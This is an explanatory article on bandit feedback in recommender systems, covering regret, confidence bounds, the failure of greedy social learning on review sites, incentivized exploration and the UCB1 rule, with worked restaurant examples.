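# Bandit feedback from recommendations: what a platform can learn from the few options it shows

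## What a platform learns when it shows only a few options

Recommender systems choose which films, articles, products or restaurants to show a person from a collection too large to show in full. Many of them record how people respond and use those responses to decide what to show next. But the platform gets feedback only on the options it shows, so if someone sees two restaurants, they can rate those two but not the hundreds that were left out.

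Researchers study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 article by Thompson and gives medical trials as its original application. A doctor sees how a patient does on one drug but not how the same patient would have done on another. Work on advertising, news pages and web search came much later but deals with the same kind of missing information.

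### The protocol

A platform has N options, an option being anything it can recommend (papers also say item, arm or action). It runs for T rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The platform chooses K of the N options and shows them.
2. An evaluation of each of those K comes back, for instance a star rating on a scale from 0 to 1, or a 1 for a click and a 0 for no click.
3. Nothing comes back about the other N − K options, and the next round begins.

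Bandit feedback is feedback about only the options shown. Textbooks usually start with the case where the platform shows one option (K = 1). In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study larger K. In their example, a platform recommends K restaurants, and the customer tries them and forms opinions of only those K. In their model, the platform then receives only the customer's ranking of the restaurants, which contains much less information than the numerical evaluations in the protocol above.

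Under full-information feedback, the platform would learn the value of every option in every round, including the options it didn't show. This is rare in recommendation but common in some other settings. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see in the evening how all the others moved. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), the protocols for full-information and bandit feedback differ in only one step. The learner earns the same payoff either way, but under bandit feedback it observes only the payoff of the action it took.

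A platform can also receive just one response to the whole page instead of an evaluation of each option. *Partial Bandit and Semi-Bandit* (2020) mentions the simplest case, in which the platform asks the user for an overall rating. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives an example from resource allocation, in which a decision-maker funds several projects at once and sees only their average return. If restaurants A and B are worth 0.8 and 0.5 to a customer and the platform sees only the average, a page showing both gives 0.65, the same as a page of two restaurants worth 0.65 each.

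A platform can work out individual values from page averages by showing different combinations. Suppose a third restaurant, C, is worth 0.2. The three possible pairs then score 0.65 (A and B), 0.5 (A and C) and 0.35 (B and C), and solving these three equations gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. But this takes three rounds, and it works only if the values don't change between rounds and the responses contain no noise. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) develops an efficient way to estimate the values of individual options from such combined scores, and treats the problem as harder than learning from separate evaluations.

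The terms for feedback on multi-option pages are easy to confuse. Papers tend to call separate evaluations of each option "semi-bandit" feedback and to keep "bandit" or "full-bandit" for a single number for the whole page. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) credits Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi with a 2012 study of single-number feedback, and Audibert and colleagues with a 2014 analysis covering single-number feedback, separate evaluations and full information.

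### The empirical mean and the time average

With separate evaluations in hand, the obvious summary is an average for each option. Write $v_s(a)$ for the value of option $a$ in round $s$, and $c_s(a)$ for the number of times $a$ appears on that round's page. The show count after $t$ rounds is $n_t(a) = c_1(a) + \dots + c_t(a)$, and the empirical mean is

$$m_t(a) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} c_s(a)\, v_s(a)}{n_t(a)}.$$

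$c_s(a)$ is usually 0 or 1, but it can be larger because some algorithms fill each slot on the page by a separate random draw, so the same option may appear twice. Liu and colleagues, who give this definition, count every occurrence. If A fills both slots in a round when it is worth 0.8, and one slot in a later round when it is worth 0.4, its show count is 3 and its empirical mean is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.67. Counting each round once would give 0.6. In their model, both appearances in a round have the same value, so the repeat gives that round more weight but adds no information about A.

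The formula gives zero divided by zero for an option that has never been shown. Liu and colleagues set every mean to 0 before the first round, a starting convention that does not indicate a low rating.

The time average is a different quantity:

$$\bar v_t(a) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s(a).$$

An option's overall average covers all rounds, including those in which the option did not appear. Under full information, the platform can compute this average directly, and it equals the empirical mean because every option counts once in every round. Under bandit feedback, the platform usually cannot compute it. The empirical mean changes only when the option appears on a page, so an option that drops out of view keeps its last empirical mean however much it improves or declines.

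### Four rounds with three restaurants

Restaurants A, B and C have the values below over four rounds. A starts well and gets worse, B never changes, and C improves sharply halfway through. The platform shows two of them per round and receives exact evaluations.

| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Page | Average value of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A, B | 0.65 |
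| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A, C | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | A, B | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | A, B | 0.45 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | | 2.05 |

A appeared in every round, so its empirical mean of 0.6 is also its time average. B appeared three times and has an empirical mean of 0.5. C appeared only in round 2 and has an empirical mean of 0.2. But C's time average is 0.55, higher than B's, and its current value is 0.9, higher than any other option's.

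Every evaluation was accurate, and the average correctly summarizes what the platform saw. But the platform has no evaluation of C from the rounds in which C was good. A's mean of 0.6 is also higher than its current value of 0.4, because the mean includes two good rounds from before A declined.

### Regret

Researchers judge how well a platform chooses by comparing its total reward with what a single option would have earned over the same rounds. The difference is called regret, and its exact definition depends on whether the options' values change over time.

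Suppose first that each option $a$ has a fixed true mean $\mu(a)$, with individual evaluations scattering around it, and that the platform shows one option $a_t$ per round. Writing $\mu^*$ for the highest of the means, Slivkins defines regret as

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

The formula uses true means on both sides, so a lucky run of clicks does not count in the platform's favour. Call $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$ the gap of option $a$. Each round in which the platform shows $a$ adds exactly $\Delta(a)$ to the regret, and a round with the best option adds nothing. Sorting the rounds by which option they showed, and taking expectations because the show counts depend on chance, gives

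$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, \mathbb{E}[n_T(a)].$$

Meng, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, state this identity for recommender systems, where the mean might be a click-through rate or the probability of a purchase. For example, if three options have means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and over 1,000 rounds the platform expects to show the second 80 times and the third 20 times, its expected regret is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 14. The 20 showings of the third option add 6 to the regret, nearly as much as the 8 added by the 80 showings of the second. When a page holds K options and its value is their average, the sum must be divided by K because each slot counts for only 1/K of the round.

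When values change from round to round there is no fixed mean to compare with. The benchmark becomes the option with the highest total over the rounds that actually took place:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{average value of the page in round } t).$$

Hartline gives this definition for one action per round, and Liu and colleagues give it for a page of K. In the restaurant example, the best fixed option, A, would have earned 2.4 and the platform earned 2.05, so its regret is 0.35.

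Always showing A is a fairly modest standard. A platform that knew the values in advance would have shown only A for two rounds and then only C for two, earning 3.4 and finishing with a regret of minus 1. Regret cannot be negative under the fixed-mean definition, where no sequence of choices beats the best option. The benchmark can also switch to a different option. If all values stay as they were in round 4, C's total passes A's in round 5, at 3.1 against 2.8. A platform that keeps showing A and B then falls a further 0.45 behind C in every round. It would see no reason to stop, because in its record A's average never falls below 0.4 and C's stays at 0.2.

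If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the platform never gets better at choosing. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. For example, regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The choice of benchmark matters when a page has several slots. Always showing A earns 2.4 only if A can occupy both slots. Liu and colleagues allow this, but a real restaurant page would presumably list each place once. In that case, with fixed means and a single best option, every page must include at least one worse option, so regret against the best option grows in proportion to T however much the platform has learned. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (Wen, 2025) instead compares the platform with the best fixed set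 of K options. In the example, that set is A and C, with an average total of 2.3, and the shortfall drops from 0.35 to 0.25.

Changing values also create a difficulty that arises even with full information. Hartline proves that any deterministic rule, meaning one that always makes the same choice given the same history, can suffer regret of at least T/2 over T rounds. In each round, the environment gives a value of 0 to the option the rule is about to choose and 1 to every other option, so the rule earns nothing. With two or more options, at least one goes unchosen in at least half the rounds, so its total value is at least T/2. The remedy is to randomise. Real restaurants' values are not set to defeat the platform's algorithm, but a worst-case guarantee is still useful because it holds however tastes change.

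### What the missing feedback costs

Wen brings together the best achievable regret for the three kinds of feedback when values may change arbitrarily. The figures count the sum of the K values on the page, compare it with the best fixed set of K, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. (Wen's own notation has K for the full number of options and S for the number shown.)

| What comes back each round | How regret grows | Relative size for N = 100, K = 5 |
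|---|---|---|
| The value of every option | K√T | 1 |
| The value of each shown option | √(NKT) | about 4.5 |
| The total for the page only | √(NK³T) | about 22 |

All three rates are sublinear. Seeing only the shown options slows learning by a factor of √(N/K) but does not prevent it, as long as the platform chooses its pages partly to learn from them. Receiving a single total instead of separate evaluations slows learning by a further factor of K, which Wen attributes to the platform getting one observation per round instead of K. The figures in the last column omit constants and assume the worst case, so they are not a forecast for any real platform. They do suggest that a site with large pages learns much more slowly if it asks only whether the customer liked the page.

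### How far an average can be from the truth

For an option with a fixed mean, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums of independent random variables that each lie within known limits. For the average $m$ of $n$ independent evaluations between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and with $n$ fixed in advance, it becomes

$$\Pr\big(|m - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

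With 100 evaluations, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 27%. With 200, it is at most 3.7%. Halving the margin to 0.05 at the same 3.7% takes 800 evaluations, because the bound depends on the square of the margin. Options whose true means are close together therefore take many evaluations to tell apart. With a single evaluation, the bound exceeds 1 for any margin below about 0.59, so it is uninformative. One bad rating, like C's in round 2, would establish very little even if C never changed.

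Hoeffding's inequality applies when the number of independent evaluations is fixed in advance. A platform instead looks at the evaluations so far before deciding whether to show an option again, so the number of times it shows the option depends on the ratings. Slivkins gives a small example. An algorithm shows an option in rounds 1 and 2, shows it in round 3 only if both evaluations were 0, and never shows it again. Suppose the option gets a click half the time. Whenever it is shown three times, the first two evaluations were 0, so the average of the three is at most one third. Those three evaluations are not an independent sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

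Slivkins repairs the argument by imagining that all of an option's possible evaluations are written on a tape beforehand, and that the algorithm reads the next entry each time it shows the option. The inequality applies to the first n entries for any fixed n. Adding up the small probabilities of failure across these lengths gives a statement that holds for every show count at once, including whichever one the algorithm reaches, but with a wider margin. This limits only the size of the error, so the averages from an adaptive algorithm can still be systematically too high or too low.

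The inequality also doesn't help when values change. One version covers independent evaluations with different means, but it guarantees only that the average lies near the mean value over the rounds sampled, which may not be the current value. If the platform had shown C a thousand times before C improved, it would have been very confident in C's old value of 0.2.

### Options the platform never shows

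If a platform has never shown an option, it has no estimate of that option's value to put a margin around. Suppose two cities are identical except that a fourth restaurant, D, has a mean value of 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. As long as the platform never shows D, every page, evaluation and average is the same in both cities, so any rule that chooses pages from that record will behave the same way in both. If the best of the other restaurants has a mean of 0.6, never showing D is correct in the first city but loses at least 0.3 per round in the second. The platform cannot tell which city it is in, however much more data it collects on A, B and C.

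The direct solution is exploration, which means showing an option to learn about it even though another looks better now. Platforms have to explore to some extent because new options keep arriving. Meng and colleagues describe Walmart's online marketplace, where sellers continuously launch products and shoppers can't react to a product until the site shows it. When a search for socks there returned a new arrival among the regular results, they attributed it to the exploratory phase of the site's learning algorithm.

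A platform can also learn about an option it did not show if it knows something that links that option to one it did show. Sometimes the link is logical. In Slivkins's pricing example, a shop that sells a customer a song at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price. More often the link is a similarity between the options. In Wen's example, a click on one pack of tissues makes a click on another pack at a similar price likely, whereas a click on a football probably does not make a click on a wheelchair more likely. Features such as an article's topic or a restaurant's cuisine can link many options in this way.

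Wen also calculates how regret grows with such links. It grows as K√T + √(αKT), where α is the size of the largest group of options in which showing one never reveals the value of another. Without links, N takes the place of α. If 100 options fall into 10 families, and showing any member of a family reveals the values of the rest, α is 10, and the second term shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. This assumes that the platform observes the value of the linked option. With tissue packs, it can only make a well-founded guess, which it cannot check for a pack it has never shown.

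## A review site where everyone picks the best-rated option

Many review sites leave the choice to the customer. Someone looking for a restaurant compares the average ratings, goes to the place with the highest one and leaves a rating that later customers can see. If everyone does this, the customers follow the greedy rule, which always shows the option with the highest empirical mean, even though nobody programmed it into the site. The ratings are bandit feedback because a restaurant gets a new one only when someone eats there. Its show count is therefore the number of ratings it has.

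*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation in a simple model with two options whose true means are fixed. Each option starts with $N_0$ ratings, which might come from journalists or paid reviewers. Customers then arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and rating, choose one option, rate it 1 or 0 and never come back. They all have the same tastes, so the ratings are free of the distortions that self-selection causes on real sites. Each customer wants the best meal for themselves. Trying a doubtful restaurant would help later customers, but the person who tries it takes all the risk.

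### One bad first rating

Suppose restaurant A has a true mean of 0.6, restaurant B has a true mean of 0.5, and each starts with one rating. A's first rating is 0 with probability 0.4, and B's is 1 with probability 0.5. Both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In that case the first customer sees an average of 0 for A and 1 for B, and goes to B. B's average will probably drift down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the total includes a 1. A's average stays at 0 because nobody goes there. Every later customer therefore chooses B and loses 0.1 on average. Expected regret grows linearly, by at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round, which comes to 20 after 1,000 customers and 20,000 after a million.

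The true figure is higher because there are other ways to fail. For instance, if both restaurants start with a 1, A can still get a couple of bad early ratings and fall behind permanently.

The opposite start, with a 1 for A and a 0 for B, has probability 0.3. It shuts out B forever, which does no harm because B is worse. But the record looks much the same whichever restaurant is shut out, as it did in the two cities with restaurant D. Someone who will eat there only once can reasonably choose the restaurant with the long record.

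### Why more initial ratings help so slowly

A site might try to avoid this by collecting more ratings before it opens. That would work very well if failure required all of A's initial ratings to be 0. The chance of ten zeros in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and with 100 initial ratings it is practically zero.

But A can fall behind without getting only zeros. For customers who follow the averages, Banihashem and colleagues prove that

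$$\Pr(\text{nobody ever chooses the better option}) \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-C' N_0 \Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the gap and C and C′ are positive constants that depend on how close the true means may come to 0 or 1. If the gap is below the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponential factor stays roughly constant and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. This is also the typical size of the error in an average of $N_0$ ratings. So the bound matters most when the two restaurants are too close for the initial ratings to separate them reliably.

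The proof sets two thresholds slightly below B's true mean and looks for two events:

- A's average over its initial ratings is below the lower threshold.
- B's average never falls below the higher threshold, no matter how many ratings B receives.

If both happen, the first customer sees B ahead and chooses B. That leaves A's average unchanged, so every later customer also sees B ahead and chooses B. The two events are independent because, in the proof, each restaurant has its own tape of ratings, as in Slivkins's argument about adaptive sampling. The chance of failure is therefore at least the product of their probabilities.

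A's bad start is not especially unlikely. When the gap and the thresholds are all at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, an ordinary sampling error in A's initial average is enough to cause it, and the chance of such an error doesn't shrink as $N_0$ grows.

B's average has to stay above its threshold forever, and the bound on the chance of this is proportional to the distance between the threshold and B's true mean. A random walk shows why. If a walker steps up with probability 0.55 and down with probability 0.45, its drift is 0.1 per step, and the chance that it never goes below its starting point is 1 − 0.45/0.55, or about 18%. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the drift falls to a tenth of that, 0.01, and the chance also falls to roughly a tenth, about 2%.

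In the proof, the distance from the threshold to B's true mean serves as the drift and is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. If $N_0$ rises from 100 to 10,000, this distance shrinks from order 0.1 to order 0.01, so a hundredfold increase in ratings lowers the bound only tenfold.

That holds only if the gap is small enough at both values of $N_0$. With a gap of 0.01, $N_0\Delta^2$ rises from 0.01 to 1 and the exponential factor changes little. With a gap of 0.1, $N_0\Delta^2$ rises from 1 to 100 and the bound becomes negligible. More initial ratings therefore protect customers well against clearly worse restaurants but poorly against slightly worse ones, although each customer also loses less by choosing a slightly worse restaurant.

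The bound is a minimum, and the real chance of failure may fall even more slowly. This is because the proof requires B's average to stay high from its first rating, while customers only start looking at it after $N_0$ ratings.

Banihashem and colleagues also ran simulations with true means of 0.55 and 0.45, and of 0.51 and 0.49. They repeated each setting 1,000 times, with 1,000 customers per run. In a significant share of runs, every customer after some point chose the worse option.

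Sensible prior beliefs don't remove the problem. Suppose there are no initial ratings, but customers have correct beliefs about how restaurant quality varies, and they expect A to be better than B by 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues prove that with probability at least 0.1, nobody ever tries B. The customers' estimate of A's lead changes as ratings arrive, but its expected value stays at 0.1. Somebody tries B only once the estimate has fallen to zero or below, so the cases where somebody tries B add nothing positive to the expected value. The 0.1 must therefore come from the cases where nobody does, and since the lead can't be more than 1, those cases must have a total probability of at least 0.1. B is the better restaurant in some of them, unless the beliefs rule that out.

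### Optimistic and pessimistic customers

Real customers don't all go by the average rating alone. Some avoid a restaurant with few ratings, and others are curious about it. Banihashem and colleagues model both by putting a margin of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ on either side of the average of n ratings. A pessimist judges each option by the bottom of this range and an optimist by the top. The number η describes how much customers allow for uncertainty, and the site can't adjust it.

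The table shows how this works for η = 1, with an established restaurant and a newer one.

| | Average | Ratings | Pessimist's view | Optimist's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established restaurant | 0.50 | 400 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Newer restaurant | 0.45 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Customers who follow the average choose the established restaurant, and so do pessimists. Optimists try the newer one.

If all customers stay within such a range, the gap is small and $N_0$ is fixed, the chance that nobody tries the better option is at least of order $e^{-c\eta}$ for some constant c. This holds even if customers differ from each other or favour recent ratings. Because η doesn't grow with the number of customers, regret is still linear in that number.

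Mild and strong pessimism both give the same kind of bound as following the average. An option that has fallen behind gets no new ratings, so its margin stays wide, while the popular option's margin narrows with every visit. Pessimists therefore have even less reason to switch.

Optimism helps a great deal. If everyone is optimistic, then for a fixed gap the regret is at most of order

$$T e^{-c\eta} + \eta,$$

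so the part that grows with T shrinks exponentially as optimism increases. If η itself grows like the logarithm of T, as in the UCB1 algorithm, the growth in regret slows to the order of log T.

Only some customers need to be optimists. If a share q are, and the rest have any attitude within the allowed range, the second term becomes η/q and the first keeps its form. With 5% optimists, the second term is 20 times larger, but it still doesn't grow with the number of customers. The optimists keep trying the better option until it has enough ratings to show its quality. Everyone else can see those ratings, and once both options have many ratings, even a pessimist's estimates are close to their true quality.

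This is encouraging for a real site, since psychologists have found that optimism is a common bias. But with moderate optimists the first term remains, so there is still some chance of permanent failure.

### When following the best average works

The greedy rule did well without exploration in some of the large-scale experiments cited in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025), but exploration was necessary in others.

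A site does better when it has a very large number of nearly equal options, because if bad luck shuts out one excellent restaurant, another that is almost as good can take its place. Earlier work shows that regret is sublinear when, for example, the means are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are far more than √T options, which is well over 1,000 restaurants for a million customers.

Choosing the option that looks best can also work well when customers differ and an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. Different customers then choose different restaurants, and what one customer reports about a feature helps predict another's experience. Slivkins and colleagues credit several groups, including Kannan and colleagues in 2018 and Bastani and colleagues in 2021, with proving near-optimal regret under these assumptions.

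Slivkins and colleagues then work out exactly when the greedy rule succeeds. They assume that customers know a finite list of possible worlds, each of which gives a mean for every option, and that the true world is on the list. The greedy rule finds the world that best fits the ratings so far and chooses the best option in that world. It succeeds, meaning that regret is sublinear whatever the initial ratings, if and only if the following condition holds:

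> For every worse option, knowing its true mean is enough to rule it out as the best.

If the condition fails, there is a "decoy", a possible world in which one of the worse options has the same mean as in the real world but is the best available. Customers who settle on that option see ratings that fit the decoy world, so they have no reason to switch.

Two tipsters who always back opposite teams meet the condition. Their success rates add up to 100%, so if the better one is right 60% of the time, the other is right 40% of the time. Customers who begin by following the worse one will eventually see a success rate near 40%, work out that the other's must be near 60%, and switch.

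The restaurants from the first example don't meet this condition, because learning that B's mean is 0.5 doesn't show whether A's is 0.6 or 0.4. Shared features don't necessarily help. Suppose a meal's value depends on two features. Relative to an ordinary meal, spicy food adds 0.6 and mild food subtracts 0.6, while live music adds 0.2 and its absence subtracts 0.2. In a decoy world, spicy food adds only 0.3 and mild food subtracts 0.3, while live music subtracts 0.1 and its absence adds 0.1.

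| Restaurant | True value | Value in the decoy world |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy, with music | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spicy, without music | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mild, with music | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mild, without music | −0.8 | −0.2 |

If a few misleading early ratings send everyone to the spicy restaurant without music, they will keep finding a value of 0.4. That is the highest value in the decoy world, so they have no reason to try the restaurant with music, which is actually twice as good. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every linear problem of this kind has a decoy, as does almost every problem in which customers know only that similar options have similar values. Links between options reduce the need for exploration but usually don't remove it on their own.

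Variation between visits can change the result. Suppose each restaurant has music on some nights and not on others, independently of the rest. Customers of the spicy restaurant then visit both with and without music and learn what music is worth, without anyone intending to explore, so the condition now holds. Even small variations can be enough if they affect every feature. But if customers know only that similar visits have similar values, decoys remain common, because people learn little from ratings about options unlike those already tried.

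Success under this condition isn't much of an argument for the greedy rule. Slivkins and colleagues show that where the condition holds, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it stops choosing an option once it is confident of the option's mean and knows the option isn't the best. Failure means only that the greedy rule has some positive chance of getting stuck. Their lower bound on that chance can be extremely small, so a site with a decoy may do well for a long time.

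### Customers who make several choices

In all these models, each customer chooses only once. But a visitor who stays in a city for a week has a reason to try an unproven restaurant on Monday, because if it is good, they can go back later in the week. If every visitor explores a little, the site might learn enough without intervening.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, find that this is usually not enough. In their model, each customer makes m choices in a row between two options and can skip a turn. Each choice takes a little effort. Customers see the full history, start from shared prior beliefs and plan their m choices to benefit themselves most. For any fixed m, there is a positive chance that customers choose the better option only a few times and then give up on it, so expected regret, averaged over the prior beliefs, grows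 linearly. This holds whether customers care about the sum of their experiences, the best one or the worst one, and for many other ways of combining them, provided the effort is small enough.

A customer explores only if the results could change their own later choices. Suppose A's estimated mean has settled at 0.6. B started with an estimate of 1/2, equivalent to one good and one bad rating, and two bad ratings then lowered it to 1/4. For a customer choosing three meals, even two good ones at B would raise its estimate only to 3/6, still below 0.6, so the customer has no reason to try it. The next customer sees the same record and reasons the same way. Even if B is better than A, with a true mean of 0.7, its first two ratings will both be bad 9% of the time.

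There are exceptions. If each restaurant's quality never varies, a customer who makes two choices and cares only about the better meal will try both places, and everyone afterwards knows which is better. Similarly, a customer who cares only about their best meal and has already had a perfect one doesn't mind where they eat next. If such customers can't skip a meal and choose at random, both restaurants keep getting ratings.

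Longer stays probably help in practice. The proven lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with m, but we don't know how the actual chance changes.

### Paying customers to explore

The site can pay customers to explore if they won't do so on their own. If the leading restaurant averages 0.50 and a less-known one averages 0.42, a discount worth 0.08 at the less-known one makes a customer who follows the averages indifferent between the two, and a larger discount makes them choose the less-known one. The site can still keep the full rating history public.

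The total cost need not be large. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) describes earlier results for customers who use empirical averages, in settings where value depends linearly on known features. For T customers, total payments of order √T are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, the payments for a million customers would be worth about 1,000 full-value meals, or a thousandth of a meal per customer.

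A site with private information may need to spend even less. The same paper proves that, once the platform has a fixed amount of initial data, customers who share its prior beliefs will willingly follow Thompson sampling, an algorithm that recommends each option with the probability that it is the best. The platform then has to pay only for the initial data, so its total spending doesn't grow with T. The two results rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that keeping some of the history private can replace much of the spending.

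### Recommending without showing the history

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) introduced the idea of using private information to encourage exploration. In its model, the platform has every past result, while each customer sees only a recommendation. Customers know the platform's policy and follow the recommendation only if it is in their own interest. Complete secrecy is a bad policy because everyone then chooses the option that looked better at the start, and full transparency is also bad because it leads to the greedy rule.

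Suppose A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.6. B's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Each value is fixed, so one visit reveals it. The first customer chooses A.

If the site publishes the result, the second customer tries B only if A turned out to be worth less than 0.5, which has a probability of 37.5%. Otherwise nobody ever tries B. If A is worth 0.6, for instance, customers never learn whether B is better, though there is a 40% chance that it is.

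Now suppose the site keeps A's value private and recommends B whenever A turned out below 0.8. A customer who is told to try B knows only that A is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 on average. B is also worth 0.5 on average, so the customer can expect to do just as well by following the recommendation. The chance that someone tries B doubles to 75%. The policy works because the customer can't tell whether A was poor or fairly good.

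The third customer is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of B may now mean that the second customer tried B and found it better. In this example, that possibility is worth 0.105 to the third customer. The site can therefore also send that customer to B when A is worth more than 0.8, with an expected loss of at most 0.1. For very high values of A, the site may decide that B isn't worth testing.

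Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy for two options with fixed values always has this form, with thresholds that rise from one customer to the next. The number of customers who end up with the worse option stays below a limit that doesn't depend on T. If the platform can also pay customers, they conclude that it should spend its whole budget on the second customer, who is the hardest to persuade. In the example, a payment of 0.05 would raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

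Some beliefs make it impossible to persuade customers to choose B. If everyone knows that A is worth at least 0.55, no result for A makes B's average of 0.5 attractive. Every customer also knows that earlier customers reasoned this way and didn't choose B, so a recommendation of B can't reflect good news about it.

When individual ratings are noisy, one visit isn't enough to judge an option, and the platform has to keep exploring. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), hide each round of exploration among many ordinary recommendations. Suppose customers believe that restaurant C is worse than A by 0.2 on average. The platform privately holds some ratings of C, and customers think there is a 20% chance that these put C ahead, by 0.1 on average. From every 11 customers, the platform picks one at random to send to C regardless of the ratings,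 and it recommends the better-looking restaurant to the other ten. The random pick loses 0.2 on average. Each of the other ten has a 20% chance of being sent to C and gaining 0.1 on average, for a total expected gain of 0.2. A customer who is told to try C therefore breaks even on average, and would come out ahead in a group of 12.

Li, Cheng and Dai (2026) apply the same idea to users with different tastes in *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates*. With probability 1/L, they recommend a product that lacks ratings, and otherwise the product that looks best for that user. They choose L so that the good recommendations make up for the exploratory ones. If users tolerate a small expected loss, the initial phase becomes shorter.

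This also affects how quickly a site can promote a new product. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) presents a model in which the best policy recommends a new product to some users even when the evidence doesn't justify it. The platform does this very little just after release, more as time passes, and not at all once the evidence is bad enough. It probably starts slowly because a platform with hardly any information about a product can't make a convincing recommendation. The first information comes from the platform's own product research and from users who try new things anyway. Che and Hörner describe this as seeding the incentive to explore. According to Hörner's summary of a talk on this work, *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, users experiment faster under this policy than under full transparency, but more slowly than is ideal. Full transparency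 may be the best policy if users can choose when to ask for a recommendation.

Real platforms face a similar choice. Kremer and colleagues cite the president of the navigation company Waze, who acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because Waze has no information about that road. The company has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will stop using the app.

### Showing each customer only some of the reviews

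Policies that rely on recommendations alone require customers to know the policy, trust the platform to stick to it, and work out what a recommendation implies. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, add that people may dislike a recommendation that comes without evidence, or the thought that the platform has singled them out for an experiment.

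Customers may also have information from outside the platform. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) notes that the main earlier models assume the platform knows everything its customers know. In the example with A and B, if a friend tells the second customer that A was worth 0.7, the customer will ignore a recommendation of B.

Immorlica and colleagues propose showing each customer only some of the real reviews. The platform decides which earlier customers' reviews each new customer will see, before it knows what the reviews contain. It can't pick reviews to make an option look good, so customers can trust the averages. If a customer sees someone's review, they also see every review that person saw. Customers then follow the averages, with the same kind of allowance for optimism and pessimism as in the model of Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues.

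In the simplest version, the platform divides early customers into groups whose members see only each other's reviews. Later customers see every group's reviews. Each group follows the greedy rule and may get stuck, but chance will lead different groups to different restaurants. In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, a single group has a 20% chance of starting with a 0 for the better restaurant and a 1 for the worse. If ten groups start independently, the chance that all ten begin this way is about one in ten million, so later customers are likely to see a reasonable number of ratings for both restaurants.

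This version learns slowly because it sets the amount of exploration in advance. If one restaurant is obviously worse, too many people in the groups still go there. If the two are similar in quality, the groups may not produce enough ratings to show which is better. Immorlica and colleagues improve on this by adding customers who see the reviews of some groups but not others. When the restaurants differ greatly in quality, nearly all these customers make the same choice. When the restaurants are similar, chance differences between the groups' reviews lead these customers to split between the two, which produces more ratings when they are useful. With several such levels, regret grows at the best possible rate for a fixed number of options, and each customer still sees a substantial part of the review history. The design also tolerates a small amount of leakage between groups.

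## UCB1: recommending with a bonus for uncertainty

A platform that chooses the options itself doesn't have to persuade anyone to explore, so it can choose as a very optimistic customer would in every round. UCB1, named after the term "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each option's empirical mean and shows the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option gets more evaluations. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that UCB1's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

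### The rule

UCB1 starts by showing every option once. After t rounds, it gives each option the score

$$m_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

and shows the option with the highest score next. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits the rule to a 1995 paper by Agrawal. Earlier rules of this kind generally needed an option's whole sequence of evaluations, while this one needs only the average and the show count.

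Suppose that after 110 rounds the platform has the following record.

| | Empirical mean | Show count | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 0.60 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Restaurant B | 0.50 | 10 | 0.97 | 1.47 |

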